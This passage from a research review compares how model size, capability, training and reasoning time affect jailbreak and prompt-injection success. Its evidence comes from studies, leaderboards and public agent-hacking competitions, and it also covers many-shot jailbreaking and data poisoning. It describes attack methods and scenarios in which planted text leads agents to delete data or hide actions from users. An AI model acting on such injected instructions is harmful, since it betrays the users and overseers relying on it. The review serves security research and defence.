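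Comparing models within a family reduces this problem, but the results still conflict. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and found no general correlation between size and vulnerability. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable in the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, but safer in Google's Gemma family. The Gemma trend is based on only two models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. *SSP-Bench* (2026) covers four sizes of Gemma 3 and gives unsafe-answer rates of 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The 27-billion model was again slightly safer than the 12-billion one, but the smallest model was the safest. The larger models often began with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful answer.

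Release dates also complicate comparisons by size. Li and colleagues report that attack success was 40.2% lower for a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model from December 2025 than for a 7-billion-parameter one from September 2023. The newer model is twice the size, but its developer also had two more years to improve the safety training. Newer models are not always safer. Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model released in August 2025, did worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was over a year older.

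Models of equal size give a better idea of how much training matters. Wang and colleagues' averages over all 12 attacks include these:

| Models | Parameters (billions) | Difference in training | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM | 2 | Example answers only | 41.7% |
| MiniCPM | 2 | Example answers, then preferences between answers | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 1.5 | Reasoning examples | 28.9% |
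| Two other R1-distilled models | 1.5 | Reasoning examples that cover safety | 6.7% and 1.6% |
| TinyLlama chat, seven versions | 1.1 | Successive releases | 25.7% to 58.8% |

The distilled models learned from answers written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues found an even bigger change when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was trained this way. Its attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 7.9% to 58.6%, while its size stayed the same.

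A model may be too weak to give a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues found that the AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive attacks never succeeded against the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model, but succeeded 87.1% and 92.9% of the time, respectively, against the 1-billion-parameter version. The smaller model complied with some plain harmful requests, so it probably failed to follow the attacks' long templates rather than recognizing them as attacks.

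*HarmBench* avoids part of this problem by counting a clear attempt as a success, even if, for example, the model writes a harmful program that doesn't work. The exception is copyright, where the model must reproduce the protected text. Plain requests for that text succeeded 4% of the time for Qwen with 7 billion parameters, 10% with 14 billion and 26% with 72 billion, probably because the larger models had memorised more of it. But counting attempts doesn't help when a model can't understand the attack.

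## Attack success and the gap in ability between attacker and target

A model with more parameters is not always more capable. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, released in 2024, answers about 45% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects such as law, physics and psychology. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, released a year earlier, scores about 38%. The smaller model was trained on far more text. If capability protects a model from jailbreaks, ranking these two by size would put them in the wrong order.

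Attack success may also depend on the attacker's capability. In attacks such as PAIR, the attacker is a second language model. Most of the comparisons so far used the same attacker against every target, so they could not show how a more capable attacker would change the results.

### More than 500 pairs of models

Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied both attacker and target, testing more than 500 pairs that included 29 targets. The attackers were language models that used rewording and persuasion, much as a human would. Each had up to 25 tries to get its target to carry out each of the first 50 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, and one success per behaviour was enough. They measured the capability of both attackers and targets by MMLU-Pro scores.

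Allowing 25 tries raises the success rates considerably. A 5% chance of success on each try becomes a 72% chance of at least one success over 25 independent tries. The rate for any one pair is also imprecise because it is based on 50 behaviours, which gives a measured rate of 50% a margin of error of about 14 points. The trends across hundreds of pairs are more reliable than the result for any one.

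Attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores. Success against a target fell steeply once the target outscored the attacker. The fit was close (R² = 0.83, where 1 would be perfect), but it excluded four early Llama models that were much harder to attack than their scores predicted.

Attack success also correlated with scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, which suggests that understanding people helps a model attack. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to measure and control how persuasive their models are.

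### The S-shaped curve

Benchmark scores and success rates both lie between 0 and 1, so a straight line through them would eventually predict impossible values. The researchers avoided this with the logit transform, which converts a proportion to log-odds, the scale Pal used for jailbreak rates. They defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

The gap is positive if the attacker is more capable and zero if the two are equal. The fitted model is then a straight line in log-odds,

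logit(attack success) = k × gap + b,

where k sets how quickly success changes with the gap and b sets the success rate between equals. Converted back to ordinary percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

An invented target with k = 2 and b = 0 shows how the formula works. Suppose the attacker scores 60% on MMLU-Pro, which is odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the target scores 80%, which is odds of 4. The gap is ln 1.5 − ln 4 = −0.98. The log-odds of success are 2 × −0.98 = −1.96, which corresponds to a success rate of 12%. With the same constants, the 60% attacker would do as follows against other targets:

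| Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.81 | 84% |
| 60% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | −0.98 | 12% |
| 90% | −1.79 | 3% |

The logit transform gives more weight to differences near the top of the scale. An improvement from 50% to 51% raises the logit by 0.04, but one from 95% to 96% raises it by 0.23. Predictions for the strongest models are therefore sensitive to small errors in their scores. If a few of the test's official answers are wrong, for example, even a perfect model would lose a few points, and each point would have a large effect on the gap.

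### A forecast for human attackers

People do not get much better at MMLU-Pro from year to year, so Panfilov and colleagues treated a human attacker as a model with a fixed score of 0.898. They then used the curve to predict how well people would do against stronger targets. As models improve, they approach and then pass that score, so the gap shrinks and becomes negative, and the predicted success rate falls. Panfilov and colleagues concluded that human attackers may become ineffective against future models.

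The forecast depends heavily on the number 0.898. Using the constants of the invented target again, the predictions for three assumptions about the human attacker are:

| Target's score | Human = 0.80 | Human = 0.898 | Human = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 90% | 16% | 49% | 82% |
| 95% | 4% | 18% | 50% |

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates that experts would get 89.8% of questions right on MMLU, an older and easier version of the test. MMLU-Pro is harder, and no single person is an expert in law, physics and psychology, so 0.898 is probably too high for an individual's score. A person's test score may also be a poor measure of jailbreaking skill, since someone who has spent years persuading chatbots to break their rules could be very good at it without knowing any physics.

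People can also use strong AI models as assistants, and their capability is then no longer fixed, so the forecast fits only those who work alone. Competitions in which people attack real systems test the forecast more directly. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) mentions that attacks saved from one such competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That agrees with the forecast, but people wrote those attacks for other models, and developers may have trained the newer ones to resist similar attacks.

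### Capability or safety training

The four excluded Llama models show that a target can be much more robust than expected from its capability. Llama 2 also had low jailbreak rates in HarmBench, and Meta's safety training is the most likely explanation. Excluding such models makes the curve fit better but also removes the clearest evidence against capability as the main cause.

For the other models, capability is correlated with age and safety training, as size was in the earlier comparisons, so either could explain why more capable models resist attacks better. But, as described earlier, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 became far easier to jailbreak after it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a method developers use to make models more capable.

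Attack success would rise with the gap even if it depended only on the attacker, because the gap includes the attacker's score. In that case, if the logits of attackers' and targets' scores were independent and equally spread, the correlation would be 1/√2, which gives an R² of 0.5. The reported fit is better than that, so something about the targets probably matters too, but it could be their safety training rather than their capability.

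The evidence about attackers is less confounded. When different attackers try the same target, the target's age, size and safety training stay the same, so they can't explain why some attackers succeed more often.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much safeguards can differ among leading models of the same period. In July 2026 the authors' organisation, FAR.AI, tested four companies' flagship models with 1,500 combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 designed by experts. A jailbreak counted as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as explosives or cyberattacks.

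| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of breaking the models varies more than a hundredfold. A difference in general capability seems unlikely to explain this. Their advice that developers add separate filters for the model's inputs and outputs suggests another cause, because such filters can protect a system even if the model inside it is easy to jailbreak. A newer version also wasn't always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but random search found more overall for Grok 4.5.

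Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could still be vulnerable despite the zeros. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the 95% upper limit on the share that would work is about 0.3%, and there are more than 100 million possible combinations. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which attacking models normally use. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) included adaptive attacks. Fable 5 resisted most attempts, but at least one type of attack succeeded more than 10% of the time. Three types that adapt or persuade accounted for 97% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5 and 94% of those of Opus 4.8.

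### Prompt injection with harmless goals

A jailbreak test partly measures whether a model recognises a harmful request. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to remove this factor in a study of prompt injection. They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools for a user and reads text that an attacker has altered. The attacker wants the model to take an unrelated and usually harmless action. In one scenario, the user asks the model to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record some health measurements. To resist the attack, the model has to recognise that the instruction didn't come from the user, because the action itself doesn't look dangerous.

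The attackers were teams of AI agents that shared notes, proposed injections and saw how the target responded. An attack succeeded only if the target used the right tool with almost exactly the intended details.

Attacks on every target succeeded more often as the attackers became more capable. The most robust models, including some that had seemed safe in public tests, were vulnerable to the strongest attackers. These results extend the main finding about attackers from jailbreaks to prompt injection, and to much newer models.

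The results for targets fit the capability explanation less well. Three models with published parameters, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, had very low resistance despite high scores on general benchmarks. If capability alone protected models, these three should have done better. Google tested its own Gemini models without the separate defences that normally surround them, so those defences can't explain their results, but training the models themselves to resist injections might.

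### Attackers with similar general ability

A benchmark score also doesn't fully measure a model's ability as an attacker. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models attack nine targets in ten-turn conversations, using 70 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer received the highest harm score, which was reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

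DeepSeek-R1 got such an answer from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%. Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, although it was a strong model for its time. It often revealed its plan to the target, or dropped its role and began steering the conversation towards safe topics. A knowledge test such as MMLU-Pro doesn't measure whether a model can conceal a plan.

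The targets differed just as widely. These are the shares of requests on which at least one of the four attackers succeeded:

| Target | Requests with a fully harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |

Llama 3.1 was one of the oldest models in this group and far from the most capable, yet only Claude resisted better. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, did worst. In Pal's tests it was among the safest of twelve models, with a jailbreak rate of 12% against published templates. The two studies used different requests and definitions of success, and Hagendorff's figures are based on the best of four attackers. Even so, the contrast suggests that resistance to fixed templates is a poor predictor of resistance to an attacker that can hold a conversation.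 When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests to DeepSeek-V3 directly, only 4% got a fully harmful answer.

Specialised training can make an attacker much better than its general ability would suggest. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models found more successful prompt injections than either human attackers or the general-purpose GPT-5.5. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) cites trained attackers with about 1 billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. A prediction based on the capability gap would have been that these small attackers would fail, because it uses general ability as a proxy for attacking skill.

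Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, measured the gap by parameter count instead of benchmark scores. They ran more than 6,000 conversations between attackers and targets with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. Harm tended to increase with the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's, but the correlation was moderate, at about 0.5. Attackers that often refused to take part caused much less harm, so an attacker's safety training can make it look less capable than it is.

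### Old models and new attackers

A released model's size and score stay fixed, but the models available to attack it improve. In the invented example, an attacker that scores 60% succeeds in 12% of its attacks on a target that scores 80%. The success rate rises to 50% for an attacker that scores 80%, and to 84% for one that scores 90%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore warn that better openly available models increase the risk to systems already in use.

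A model's published attack success rate thus reflects the attacks available when it was measured. Kurakin and colleagues describe 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences that had reduced success rates to nearly zero against fixed attacks written in advance. Attacks that a language model rewrote in response to each failure succeeded more than 90% of the time against the same defences.

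Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. If researchers test a 2024 model with 2024 attackers and a 2026 model with 2026 attackers, the attacks may succeed equally often even though the newer model is far more robust. Testing both models with the same attackers avoids this, but the result applies only to attackers of that strength, because weak attackers may fail against both models and very strong ones may succeed against both.

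### The usefulness of a jailbroken answer

A more capable model may be harder to jailbreak, but a successful jailbreak can give the attacker more capable help. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), from Anthropic, measured how much worse models perform on questions placed inside a jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively weak model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%.

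Part of the test used difficult but harmless science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, so refusals had little effect on the result. The largest losses in accuracy came from jailbreaks that hide the request in a complicated cipher. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded the text successfully also tended to answer more accurately (r = 0.79).

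This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation that some very small models have low jailbreak rates because they can't follow a long or disguised request. More capable models don't have that accidental protection. An attacker who gets past a strong model's safety training also gets a better answer, so a lower attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed against a weak model but only a tenth of the answers are usable, the attacker gets four usable answers. If only 10 attacks succeed against a strong model but nine of the answers are usable, the attacker gets nine.

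## Two public competitions to break AI agents

Most of the attacks described so far came from programs or fixed lists. Two public competitions instead offered people cash prizes for breaking leading models. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran both, and the UK government's AI Security Institute was one of the sponsors. The targets were agents, which are language models that use tools for tasks such as sending email, editing files or buying goods.

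### The 2025 challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from eight developers. In each of the 44 scenarios, an agent had a job, simulated tools and a set of rules, and attackers tried to make it break a particular rule.

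Some attacks were direct, with the attacker typing to the agent. In one scenario, the agent is a clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker poses as one patient and tries to see another's file. Other attacks were indirect, with the attacker putting text where the agent would read it. In one scenario, the attacker can write only the description of a local event, which a calendar assistant will find in a search. The description has to make the assistant delete all the user's appointments for the year.

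More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers broke every model on every behaviour they targeted. Indirect attacks had much higher success rates:

| Attacker's goal | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopt a forbidden objective | 7.0% | – |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

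The direct and indirect attacks used different scenarios, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

The rates also depend on whether successes are counted per attempt or per user session. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, but the paper's overall average is 12.7%. Zou and colleagues divided by user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. If that explains the whole difference, people made about 3.7 attempts per session. Gray Swan gives rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models, which is consistent with the 3.4% figure.

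Some attacks were wrongly counted as successes. In one scenario, an attack was supposed to succeed only if the agent knowingly sold insulin above the legal price. A participant told the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated as usual, which made a tenfold price seem fair, but the automatic judge still counted the sale as a violation.

Zou and colleagues later used a stricter judge to select 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one try per scenario, the attacks worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, they worked in nearly all scenarios on most models. Two of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so nobody had adapted the attacks to them.

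### Size and capability in the 2025 results

Zou and colleagues concluded that robustness had only a limited correlation with size, capability or thinking time. The evidence on size is the weakest, because most developers don't publish parameter counts. It comes mainly from comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The researchers describe GPT-4.5 as an order of magnitude larger and clearly more capable, but not proportionally more robust. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on the other. This is a counterexample to the idea that size alone gives strong protection, but a single pair of models can't show how robustness generally changes with size.

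To see whether capability mattered, they compared models' scores on the GPQA science test with the success rates of attacks first used on other models. More capable models tended to be harder to attack, which they acknowledge as a "non-negligible negative correlation". They gave it little weight because of exceptions such as o3-mini and o4-mini, which have similar capabilities but differ considerably in robustness.

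Exceptions are common even when a correlation is strong. If capability and attack success follow a joint bell-shaped distribution with correlation *r*, the chance that the more capable of two randomly chosen models is also the more robust is

1/2 + arcsin(−*r*)/π.

| Correlation between capability and attack success | Chance that the more capable model is more robust |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.3 | 60% |
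| −0.5 | 67% |
| −0.7 | 75% |

Even with a correlation of −0.7, one pair of models in four would go against the trend. The 2025 results therefore show that capability doesn't reliably predict how robust a particular model is, but they don't show that the two are unrelated.

### Indirect attacks that stay hidden

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. All the attacks were indirect. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent, and a planted message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

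The attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The organisers asked developers to turn off separate filters, so the results apply to the models and not to finished products.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with the 27.1% for indirect attacks in 2025, because the scenarios, the models, and the definitions of success and of a try all differed.

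The secrecy requirement widened the gap between these two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on its answer. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the attempts that produced the harmful action passed the check, so the 0.5% success rate of attacks against it implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini as against Claude under the competition's rules, but Gemini took the harmful action only about 8 times as often.

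### Model family and capability

The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success in the second competition was −0.31 (p = 0.3). With 13 models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.55 to be statistically significant. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.74 to +0.29, so the data don't rule out that capability strongly protects models against attack.

Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The Claude and GPT-5 models resisted attacks better than most of the others. More capable Claude models were more robust, with attacks succeeding 1.3% of the time on Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. The more capable of Amazon's two Nova models was also the more robust. Capability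 may therefore improve robustness among models from one developer, with differences between developers hiding the effect in the full set.

However, the competition did not test training directly. "Family" covers everything a developer does differently, including data, safety training and network design. Since most of the developers keep parameter counts secret, size could also account for some of the differences between families.

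Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so effort was uneven. The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, produced roughly 88% of the activity, and a single inventive person could noticeably raise a model's rate. The organisers hid the models' names and varied their order so that people could not choose targets by reputation. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates. Still, skilled people who want prizes may give up sooner on a robust model, which would make it look even more robust.

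### A 0.5% success rate over many tries

A low success rate per try can still mean a high risk for a system that reads thousands of messages. If tries were independent, the formula for repeated jailbreaks would give these chances of at least one success:

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

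Real attempts are not independent, partly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have broken it in about 30 scenarios, but they broke it in only 13.

If those 13 of the 37 scenarios share all the risk, the success rate in them is 0.5% × 37/13, or about 1.4% per try. An attacker who picks one of the 37 at random and attacks it 1,000 times has a 35% chance of success, not 99.3%. An attacker who knows which scenarios are vulnerable is almost certain to succeed in as many tries.

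Tests of a later model show how far off an estimate can be when it assumes that tries are independent. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% within 200 tries. If the tries had been independent, the chance would have reached 86% after ten. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The model was the same in both settings, so its size can't explain the difference.

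Learning can have the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one message failed can write a better one. In the second competition, the number of successful attacks on some models rose sharply when people discovered a template that worked in many cases. One such template, which presented the task as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Chance also affects the results, because many successful attacks failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model.

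### One-way transfer

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks on one model also work on others. They reran 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, on the 13 original models and two more. Attacks that had worked on robust models usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare:

| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on other models |
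|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81%, depending on the model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks on robust models seem to exploit basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often seem to use simpler tricks. The 2025 competition showed a similar pattern.

Selection could produce the same pattern without any difference in kind. If each attack has a certain strength and each model a certain resistance, an attack strong enough to break the most resistant model will also break the rest. The attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 also came from the few scenarios in which anyone had broken it, and these may be easier to attack on every model. A fairer test would compare attacks on Opus and Qwen from the same scenarios.

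Because attacks transfer in only one direction, attacks that worked on a weak model are a poor test of a strong one. A test using only the 276 Qwen attacks would have given Claude Opus 4.5 a perfect result, even though people had found other attacks that worked on it. A weak model is not necessarily small, since the Qwen model has 235 billion parameters.

### Thinking time

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers can let a model think for longer without changing its parameters, so thinking time is separate from size. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of thinking time on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker controlled that passage and tried to make the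 model answer 42 whatever the problem was.

More thinking generally made such attacks less successful, and in many cases their success rate fell to nearly zero. It also helped against instructions planted in web pages. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks. With harmful requests, however, attackers often found a wording that the rules did not clearly forbid answering, and more thinking did not reliably help.

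In the 2025 competition, reasoning before answering made little difference to how well models resisted attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more robust with thinking turned on, but longer reasoning had almost no effect on o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was no more robust than Gemini models that don't.

The two studies may have reached different results because they used different types of attack. Zaremba and colleagues list several things a model needs to stay safe under attack, including the ability to tell instructions from data, knowledge of the rules, and the ability to apply them to an unfamiliar case. They say their results concern only the last of these. Many attacks in the competition targeted the first, for example by imitating the developer's instructions or the model's own reasoning. A model that mistakes a forged instruction for a real one could still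 follow it after a long period of reasoning. Neither study tested this explanation.

The second competition can't settle the question, because the organisers turned thinking off for ten of the 13 models. They left it on for Kimi K2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the most vulnerable of the 13. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the saved attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. The saved attacks included 211 that had already worked on the thinking version, so the test probably understated the benefit of thinking. But the two versions may also differ in training.

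Two later studies suggest when thinking helps. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that more thinking can make smaller open models more robust too, but that it consistently reduces robustness if the intermediate reasoning is accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that thinking adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that model size does not explain this.

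Kurakin and colleagues found that automated attackers also did better when they could read the target's reasoning. With up to 150 tries per scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke another copy of itself in 27% of scenarios when the reasoning was hidden and 39% when it was visible. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the rate rose from 0% to 8%.

### The newest models

The second competition now runs regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds between the start of 2026 and August. Attacks saved from the competition now rarely work on some of the newest models, which is consistent with the forecast about human attackers. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark.

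Automated attackers still succeed. With up to 320 tries per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon broke itself in 34% of the scenarios built by Kurakin and colleagues, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90%. Results for three open models show how much depends on the attacker:

| Model | Reflection: one fixed attack | Kurakin and colleagues: up to 320 adaptive tries |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 99% |
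| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.0% | 99% |

Reflection placed the same message, written to look as if it came from the user, in each of 949 test cases. Developers may have trained their models to recognise this well-known attack. Reflection's attack was also meant to cause harmful actions, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger, whereas the other study mostly used harmless ones.

Reflection's test also provides some evidence about size. Inkling 1T, whose name suggests about a trillion parameters, followed the planted instructions in 43.4% of cases, more than any other model tested. The much smaller GPT-OSS-120B did so in 32.5%. Reflection then added a short policy to the developer's instructions, telling the model to treat tool outputs as data, not instructions. The rates fell to 1.1% for Inkling 1T and 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B, so the larger model became the less vulnerable of the two without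 any change in its parameters. An attacker who knew about the policy might have found a way around it.

*INFUSE* (2026), another set of prompt-injection tests, reports attack success rates of 26.3% against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against GPT-5-Nano, a small version of GPT-5. The small model may have followed fewer injections because it was less able to carry them out. It also appears to have faced some attacks that the other two did not, so the comparison is not exact.

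Reflection made a more controlled comparison while developing Beam. It used the same data and method to train two versions of the model responsible for Beam's safety behaviour, one with 100 billion parameters and one with 501 billion. The larger version wrongly refused about half as many harmless requests, but its score for refusing harmful ones was 3.1% lower. This early test mixed ordinary requests with attempts to get around the model's rules, so it doesn't measure resistance to attack alone.

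## Long-prompt attacks and poisoned training data in larger models

Some attacks succeed only if the model learns something from the attacker. The attacker might fill a prompt with misleading examples, slip documents into the training data, or plant an instruction that the model must understand to follow. Larger models generally learn more from the same number of examples, so these attacks should work better on them. This would explain why some elaborate, readable jailbreaks succeeded more often on the larger of the small chatbots, although those models differed in many other ways.

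Models can learn from a prompt as well as from training. This is called "in-context learning", and it lets a model pick up a pattern without any change to its parameters. For example, given "cat: chat, dog: chien, bird:", a model can continue with "oiseau" without being told to translate into French.

### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

During 2023, the longest prompt that leading models could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million, the length of several novels. The 2024 conference paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, showed that attackers could use the extra room by filling a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant gives harmful answers, then putting the real request at the end.

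Five such examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On yes/no questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to get harmful answers from five models from four developers, including a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral and a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta.

If *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after *n* examples, the results followed a power law:

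average of −ln *P* = C × n^(−α) + K.

The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and zero when it is certain. C sets the model's initial resistance, α sets how fast that resistance falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is the level it approaches in very long prompts. Harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, followed the same kind of pattern. The attack may therefore depend on the model's ordinary ability to learn from a prompt, which developers want to keep.

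Anil and colleagues then attacked Claude 2.0 models of several sizes. Larger models had a higher α and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of success. The paper labels the sizes only from "tiny" to "huge", so nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much α rises when the parameter count doubles.

An invented example shows why α matters so much. Two models answer yes/no questions, K is zero, and C is 8 for both. The number of examples that gives the attacker a 50% chance is (C/0.693)^(1/α):

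| | Smaller model (α = 0.4) | Larger model (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed when C = 8 | 450 | 59 |
| Examples needed when C = 16 | 2,560 | 187 |

Doubling C multiplies the required number by 5.7 for the smaller model but by only 3.2 for the larger one. A defence that raises C without lowering α therefore gives less protection to the model that learns faster.

Ordinary safety training had this limitation, since it raised C but did not lower α. Anil and colleagues also trained models to give harmless answers to attack prompts with up to ten examples, then tested them with up to thirty. The attack again started from a lower chance of success, but each further example helped it about as much as before.

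A much simpler defence, adding a warning before and after the prompt, worked better. It cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful for ordinary requests.

Larger models do not learn faster from prompts on every task. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters fitted a different formula:

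average of −ln *P* = C₁(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + C₂(1 + N/N₀)^(−β),

where *P* is now the probability of the target answer, *N* is the parameter count and the other letters are constants. Only the second term depends on size. Larger models gave better answers from the start, but additional examples helped models of every size equally. This formula did not fit the questions about psychopathy, one of the malevolent traits. The steeper slope in larger models is therefore a finding about some tasks, including harmful ones, and not a general law.

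*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that prompts with 256 examples never succeeded against a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests on sets of 50 and 80 requests. However, filters on OpenAI's service blocked the prompts before the model could answer, so the test doesn't show how the model alone would have responded.

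### Fine-tuning on tainted data

In data poisoning, an attacker puts harmful examples into a model's training data. Wan and colleagues compared three model sizes in an early experiment. In one test the two larger models were easier to poison than the smallest, but in another the largest was the hardest to poison.

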